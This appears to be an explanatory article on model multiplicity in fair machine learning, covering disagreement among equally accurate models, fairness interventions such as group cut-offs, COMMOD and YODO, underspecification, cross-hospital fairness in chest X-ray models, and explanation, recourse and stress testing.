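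Models varied about as much under a loose fairness requirement as under a strict one. A third intervention, called Leveraging, produced models that agreed on 90% of the students. Both results suggest that the instability comes largely from particular algorithms, and that developers can avoid some of it by choosing a different one.

### Why fair models can disagree more

Long and colleagues give a simple example of how a fairness requirement can create a choice between models. Suppose a model has one variable and a single cut-off, and the most accurate cut-off is 0. Average odds there is 0.15, but the developer requires 0.10 or less, so the cut-off has to move. In the example, one position below 0 and another above are equally accurate and equally fair. The requirement therefore replaces a single best model with two, which treat everyone between the two cut-offs differently.

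Requiring models to be both accurate and fair provably puts no useful limit on disagreement between them. If each model may be wrong about a share ε of people, a set of more than 1/ε models can all be perfectly fair by some measures and still disagree about every person.

Among the bank's 200 applicants, seven models could each mislabel 15 of the 100 people in group A and 15 of the 100 in group B. All seven would have 85% accuracy in both groups, so their MUD would be zero. Together they would make 105 mistakes in each group, which is enough for every applicant to get the wrong label from at least one model and the right label from another. This is a constructed worst case and doesn't predict what ordinary training will produce.

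As a remedy, Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several fair models. Suppose two developers each average m models trained with different seeds. For any one person, the probability that the two averages differ by ν or more is at most

4 · exp(−ν²m / 2)

The bound is loose. It requires about 880 models to guarantee with 95% probability that the averages differ by less than 0.1. In the experiments, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the other education dataset was enough to make the least stable scores vary no more than those of single baseline forests, and the averaged models stayed fair.

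People whose average score is close to the cut-off can still get different labels from different averages. The average of several fair models need not be fair, although it was here. Training dozens of large models also takes a lot of compute. Averaging reduces only the variation caused by the seed, so a developer who averages 30 ROC models will still affect different people than one who averages 30 models from another method.

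### Changing only the cut-offs

Several methods are designed to stay close to the baseline, but they keep different parts of it. Group-specific cut-offs keep the most, since they leave the weights, the scores and the order within each group unchanged. For demographic parity, the developer picks one approval rate for all groups and sets each group's cut-off to produce it.

The bank approves 62 of 100 people in group A and 36 of 100 in group B. With a common approval rate of 49%, it would refuse the 13 lowest-scoring people it had approved in group A and approve the 13 highest-scoring people it had refused in group B. A common rate of 62% or 36% would also change 26 decisions, all to approvals at 62% and all to refusals at 36%. The bank can therefore decide openly who gains and who loses, which is much harder with a retrained network.

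In Goethals and colleagues' experiments, separate cut-offs reduced the approval gap on Adult from 26 points to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.3%. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 37.6 points to 1.4 and accuracy from 75.8% to 72.7%. How many labels change depends on the original gap. In Krco and colleagues' tests, TO changed 8.57% of labels on Adult but only 1.03% on the credit card data, where the baseline was already fairly even.

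Equalized odds is harder to reach with a single cut-off per group, which usually can't equalize two error rates. The standard solution is to randomize some decisions. This probably explains why, when TO was used to target equalized odds on Adult, it changed 4.61% of labels in an average run, but only 1.56% of labels were changed in every run. A related method reverses randomly chosen labels within each group, so a person with a high score can lose an approval while someone with a lower score keeps one.

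Goethals and colleagues accept that a method that reorders people may be better when the developer can't use group membership at decision time.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps nearly all the weights but does not limit how many predicted labels change. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* recommends a version in which the developer replaces the last layer of a trained network and freezes the rest. The developer then trains the new layer with a fairness penalty, using a small sample with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. In a ResNet18 with two possible labels, the last layer has about 1,000 of the network's 11 million weights.

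Retraining only the last layer can work only if the frozen layers already contain the information that a fair model needs. The researchers tested this with a network that identified blond hair in CelebA photographs. It classified 94.6% of all photographs correctly, but only 26.8% of those in its worst group. They isolated the hair in thousands of photographs and retrained the last layer on 428 of the resulting images. On the remaining images, accuracy was 87.8% overall and 86.3% in the worst group. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different images, but the network had clearly learned to recognize hair color in every group, and its last layer had been combining that information badly.

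The same technique can let organizations share most of a model while using different definitions of fairness. In federated learning, several organizations train a common model without pooling their data. *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025) proposes that each organization then retrain only the last layer, using its own data and definition of fairness. The frozen layers preserve what the model learned from the other organizations' data.

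### Penalizing every changed decision

Laugel, Grari and Detyniecki, who had worked on FRAME, later helped develop COMMOD. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* states its goal as finding the most accurate model that reaches a chosen level of fairness while changing at most a share p of the baseline's labels. No labels can change if p is 0, and the problem becomes ordinary fairness training if p is 1.

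COMMOD leaves the baseline alone and trains a small second model that multiplies its raw score z(x) by a factor r(x):

new probability = σ(r(x) · z(x))

Here σ turns a raw score into a probability, and a positive raw score means approval. A factor r of 1 leaves a person's probability unchanged, other positive factors make it more or less extreme, and only a negative factor reverses the label. COMMOD penalizes the average of (r − 1)², while an adversary trained to predict people's group from the new scores pushes the model toward fairness.

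The average penalty is at least as large as the share of people whose label changes, because every reversed label needs a factor below 0, which adds more than 1 to the sum of the penalties. If the average penalty is 0.08, at most 8% of labels have changed.

In one example on COMPAS, COMMOD raised the p%-rule from 60% to 78% by changing 8% of the labels, while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. Across COMPAS and Law School, it generally changed fewer labels than adversarial debiasing and two other methods at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. The difference was small for models that were still quite unfair and larger for fairer ones.

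COMMOD is also designed to make its changes easy to describe. It computes the factor from a few weighted sums of the input variables, which the researchers call concepts. In the COMPAS example, one concept responded mainly to older defendants and the other to a particular type of crime. To test whether the changes were easy to describe, the researchers trained small decision trees to predict whose label each method had changed. The trees predicted COMMOD's changes better than those of its competitors, so its changes followed simpler rules.

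The researchers also proved that mixing approvals in one group with refusals in the other never raises the p%-rule faster than using only the more effective of the two. Suppose the bank can change only ten decisions. Approving ten more people in group B raises the p%-rule from 58% to 74%, refusing ten more in group A raises it to 69%, and five of each raises it to 72%. The proof ignores accuracy, and a mixture may be more accurate.

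### Moving along a line between two models

The other methods produce one fair model at a time. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train a whole range of models at once. Their method, YODO, learns two sets of weights for the same network, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for accuracy and fairness together. Every point on the straight line between them is a usable model:

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

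For each batch of training data, YODO picks a random α between 0 and 1, builds the corresponding network and minimizes

prediction loss + α · (demographic parity gap) + β · cos²(ω₁, ω₂)

After training, the user chooses α, from 0 for the most accurate model to 1 for the fairest. Each person's score changes gradually with α, so a small increase reverses the predicted labels only of people near the cut-off.

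Han and colleagues compared YODO with 20 separately trained networks on census data and CelebA photographs. It usually offered about the same combinations of accuracy and fairness, and sometimes better ones. YODO needs twice the memory and took 36% longer to train than a single network on average. On one employment dataset, it took 4.25 seconds, while 100 separate networks at 3.53 seconds each would take about 353. (The paper's summary swaps the two times, which makes the saving look larger.)

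The last term in the loss pushes the cosine similarity between the two ends of the line toward 0, because Han and colleagues want the line to cover a diverse range of models. If the ends are exactly orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the accurate end and the model at α is 0.95 at α = 0.25, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.32 at 0.75. These values follow from the geometry of the line, so they would be the same whether the gap had shrunk by 1 point or by 20. A low cosine between an accurate and a fair model can therefore result from the developer's choice of loss, which matters for anyone who uses weights to measure change.

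### Does the baseline deserve to be preserved?

Supporters of minimal change worry about disrupting a model that people already rely on. Experts may have spent months validating it, and they haven't checked the decisions that change. Customers may also lose trust when decisions shift for no visible reason. Krco and colleagues and the COMMOD paper both cite a study in which inconsistent weather forecasts reduced people's trust. Fewer changes are also easier to explain. A lender that lowers one cut-off can tell every affected applicant what happened, which is often impossible after retraining a network.

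These arguments depend on the baseline having been validated or used to make decisions about people. In most fairness research it has been neither, because the baseline is a network newly trained for comparison. Staying close to such a baseline is arbitrary, since an intervention that did so would have affected different people if the baseline had been trained with another seed.

Changing as few predictions as possible can also preserve unfairness in the baseline. If the baseline underrates mothers compared with other women, separate cut-offs for men and women will leave mothers ranked too low among women. A limit on changed labels also discourages developers from helping small subgroups, such as the young women in Adult, once the overall gap has closed.

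The number of changes also doesn't show whether they were correct. With two labels, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the number of each can be calculated from the total number of changes and the difference in accuracy. In the COMPAS example, COMMOD changed 8% of labels and lost 4 points of accuracy, so it corrected about 2% of labels and got another 6% newly wrong. Adversarial debiasing on Adult changed 11.55% and lost 1.3 points, so it corrected about 5.1% and got 6.4% newly wrong. The datasets differ too much for these figures to show which method is better. A change that corrects a wrongful refusal benefits the person affected, so changing fewer labels is not better for everyone.

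Minimal change therefore makes most sense for a model already in use that ranks people well within each group but has a gap between groups as its main fault. If the baseline's ranking depends heavily on the random seed, a developer could average several baselines before adjusting the cut-offs. The changes would still be few and easy to explain, and they would depend much less on any single training run.

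## Same predictions for different reasons

Two models that approve the same current applicants can disagree about future ones, unless both compute the same function, as the two-neuron network and its reordered and rescaled copies do. Different weights are harmless in that case, but they matter under procedural multiplicity, when the models agree only on the data that someone has checked. Cosine similarity can be low and test agreement 100% in both situations, so we can't distinguish them using these two numbers alone.

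### Two credit scores that always match

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from two bureaus and records each one as points above or below the lender's cut-off. In the test data, the bureaus give every applicant the same score. One linear model uses only the first bureau's score, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). Both approve applicants whose result is above zero. The cosine similarity of the weights is 0, but the models' predictions match for 100% of the test applicants.

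The test data contain 100 people from each of two groups, and the scores have the same distribution in both:

| Points above the cut-off | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | 36 | 36 |
| 11 to 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 to 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 or fewer | 40 | 40 |

Both models approve 60 people in each group, so neither has an approval gap.

The second bureau then stops giving credit for rent paid on time. Everyone in group B rents and loses 20 points, while everyone in group A owns a home and loses none. The first bureau's scores stay the same, and so does everyone's ability to repay. If the same 200 people apply again, the lender gets these results:

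| Weights | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 60 | 60 | 0 points |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 60 | 48 | 12 points |
| (0, 1) | 60 | 36 | 24 points |

The model that uses the second score now refuses 24 people in group B whom it used to approve. It disagrees with the first model on 12% of all applicants, and 24 points is the largest gap possible between two groups of equal size at that disagreement rate.

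A penalty on large weights would produce the model in the middle row, which still depends partly on the second score and develops half the gap.

Nothing in the original test data favors the first model. If the first bureau had changed its formula instead, the first model would have developed the gap. The lender would have to know something about how the bureaus calculate their scores to judge which formula is more likely to change. Monthly and annual income are a safer pair. As long as the records are correct, one is always 12 times the other, so it makes no difference which a model uses.

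### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that real systems have the same problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict equally well on new data from the same source. This is close to the Rashomon effect, but they focus on how differently these models behave on data from other sources.

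Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink, so a model that looks for ink can be the most accurate on their photographs, and retraining will keep producing models with that flaw. When a procedure is underspecified, an equally accurate model without the flaw may exist, but nothing in training favors it.

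D'Amour and colleagues' genetics experiment resembles the example of the two credit scores. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers often sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. The team built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eyes, each with a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, who resembled the people in the training data. On "non-British" participants their errors varied far more, and a model's rank among the British participants was only weakly correlated with its rank among the others (0.135).

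Neural networks can diverge in the same way when only the random seed differs. The researchers trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. In another experiment, 30 large image classifiers disagreed on about 9% of ordinary test photographs and 25% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The classifiers also made many more mistakes on the unusual photographs, which left more room for disagreement.

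The evidence on fairness is mixed. Among ten copies of a system that identifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain this for three of the four types the researchers tested. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

The result was clearer for language models. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of BERT 20 times each on the same kind of pronoun task that Sellam and colleagues used. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between their gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not reliably have stronger or weaker associations.

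Averaging several models reduces the effect of the random seed, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that it may not help with new data. If some of the models rely on a variable that is about to change, their average will rely on it too. They recommend using knowledge of the application to set additional requirements for choosing among the good models.

### Fairness in one hospital and the next

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that is fair in one hospital stays fair in others. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five methods meant to make models fairer or more robust. Each network either detected one of three conditions or identified X-rays that showed no problem. The researchers compared how often the networks wrongly cleared ill patients across groups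 defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several of the fairness methods closed gaps on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance. For an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and some of the methods removed it.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other institutions in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but those with small fairness gaps in Boston did not always have small gaps elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks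 that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, and below 0.5 in three more.

Yang and colleagues trained another network on X-rays from Stanford, where it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often. In Boston, it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men, because its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

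To find out what the networks had learned about patients, the researchers froze each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. The better this classifier worked, the larger the network's fairness gap in Boston tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognize X-rays that showed no problem, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung.

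This measure also helped to choose a model for other hospitals. Among networks with good overall performance, those whose features revealed least about patients' groups had smaller gaps at the other hospitals, on average, than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this difference, which is far smaller than a comparison over 42 settings can give. The test probably treated 1,000 resamples of the same settings as separate observations, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

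A network can contain information about age without using it to diagnose disease, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so removing the information is a better test of whether it matters than detecting it. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took image features from existing networks and erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could read from them. A new classifier trained on the edited features had smaller gaps between age groups in how often it wrongly cleared ill patients. This supports the idea that demographic information contributes to unfairness, at least for age. The experiment used only X-rays from Stanford, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

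Other recent work suggests that many of these gaps depend on the cut-off. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record patients' race. Within each hospital, no model ranked X-rays with a condition above those without it significantly better for one race than for another. But when the same cut-off was used for all patients, the rate of false alarms often differed between races. At one hospital the difference was significant for 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. At the other it was significant for 54 models, with a median of 6.

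Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they used features from networks trained in different ways, and even from a network with random weights. The gap in false alarms therefore doesn't depend on one way of representing the images. A hospital could reduce the gap by adjusting the cut-offs without retraining the model, but cut-offs that work in one hospital may not suit another, where the same models have a different gap.

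Lotfinia and colleagues also warn against pooling data from different hospitals, because a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between groups of patients. Yang and colleagues merged five outside datasets for their main comparison, so this may affect some of their results for age and sex. Their results for race are not affected, because only one of the five datasets records race.

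Fairness sometimes carries over to a new hospital. *FairREAD* (2024) describes a method that removes demographic information from the image features, adds patients' recorded characteristics back separately and gives each group its own cut-off. The researchers trained models on Stanford X-rays to detect an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, then tested them in Boston. *FairREAD* did better than all the methods they compared it with, in both performance and fairness. But the test covered only two conditions and one new hospital, and the smallest fairness gap in a comparison could still be large.

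### Explanations and advice

When models rely on different variables, the same decision has different explanations. If a lender refuses an applicant whose scores from two credit bureaus are both 10 points below the cut-off, an accurate explanation would mention only the first bureau's score under one model and only the second's under the other.

Rudin and colleagues fitted models to the FICO loan data that were similarly accurate but relied on different information. Boosted decision trees relied most on an external estimate of the applicant's risk, while the two-layer additive model hardly used that estimate and relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. A lender could reasonably use either model, and could give applicants quite different explanations depending on which it chose.

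More data can reduce this disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared explanations from well-performing models on five datasets, including German credit and COMPAS data. They used SHAP, which assigns each input variable a share of the prediction based on how the prediction changes as variables are added in different combinations. With fewer than 128 training examples, the explanations varied widely between models, but they became more alike as the training data grew. The researchers note that neural networks still need to be tested. More data would not help with the two credit scores, because if both scores match for every applicant, even a million applicants wouldn't show which bureau a model should rely on.

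The choice of model also affects recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant to raise the first score by 25 points, from −10 to 15, and the second score stays at −10:

| Weights | Result if only the first score rises to 15 | Result if both scores rise to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 15 (approved) | 1 (approved) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 (approved) | 1 (approved) |
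| (0, 1) | −10 (refused) | 1 (approved) |

The advice works under two of the models but fails if the lender has switched to the third. Raising both scores by 11 points works under all three.

*ElliCE* looks for advice of the second kind. For a linear model, it estimates the lowest score that any near-optimal model would give a person with characteristics x:

lowest score = θ̂ · x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

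Here θ̂ is the weight vector of the reference model, ε is the tolerance, and the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂ in each direction. The method finds the smallest change to x that lifts even this lowest score above the cut-off. If two variables always matched in the training data, moving weight from one to the other hardly increases the loss. The subtracted term is therefore large for someone whose values for the two variables differ, so the method will tend to advise raising both.

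The guarantee covers an ellipsoid around the reference model's weights, which for most models only approximates the Rashomon set. For neural networks, *ElliCE* varies only the last layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network retrained from a new seed, whose earlier layers may have learned to use other variables.

### Testing for differences that predictions hide

Scrambling variables, as Rudin and colleagues did, is one of the simplest ways to compare how two models work. It needs no access to their weights and, unlike cosine similarity, also works for models of different kinds. If the lender had randomly shuffled the second bureau's scores among applicants before that bureau changed its formula, the model with weights (0, 1) would have changed about 48% of its decisions, and the model with weights (1, 0) would have changed none.

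However, the scrambled data contain unrealistic applicants. One might have a very high score from one bureau and a very low score from the other, a combination that no real applicant had. A complex model's behavior on these applicants may have little to do with how it treats real people. The result is also an average, so it can hide a variable that matters only for a small group. And two models can depend on income equally but in opposite ways, with one favoring high incomes and the other low ones.

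Researchers can compare two neural networks by their hidden layers' responses instead of their weights. For each network, they calculate the dot product of the responses to every pair of inputs in a set, then check whether the two resulting tables are similar. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its table, so this method avoids one of the main problems with cosine similarity of weights.

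It doesn't avoid all of them. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) constructed networks with one hidden layer that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated tables, and others that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. Adding hidden neurons with an outgoing weight of zero, for example, changes the hidden layer's responses but never the output. Duplicating or rescaling neurons can also change the tables. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function removes this ambiguity. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such weights, so a low similarity between tables may be harmless and a high one may hide a real difference.

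Yang and colleagues tested whether hidden features reveal a patient's group, which is more directly related to fairness. But *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that hiding this information is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. Requiring equal error rates is a weaker demand than requiring features that reveal nothing about the group. The paper adds that some demographic information may help a model diagnose patients.

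The most practical way to check whether models make the same predictions for different reasons is to change the inputs and count how many predictions change. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests and describe three kinds. A developer can compare performance across groups, measure it on data from a different source, or alter individual cases and see whether the predictions change as they should.

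One study altered patient records to test a system that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients. It shifted the recorded time of day and removed the results of blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to these changes, and the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients or times in each network. A version trained without the time of day predicted equally well on ordinary data, so the system had not needed that information.

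A stress test covers only the change that someone thought to make. The lender could have found the 24-point gap in advance by subtracting 20 points from group B's second score, but only if someone had considered that a bureau might change its formula. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 language models a range of tests of logical inference and found that results on different tests were mostly weakly correlated.

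Some changes are also hard to define. A developer can easily replace "he" with "she" in a sentence or change the recorded sex in a loan application, although other facts in the application may still reflect the applicant's sex. Deciding what a woman's chest X-ray would look like if she were a man with the same disease is much harder. An image generator could produce such an X-ray, but if the diagnosis then changed, the cause might be an unrelated detail that the generator had altered.
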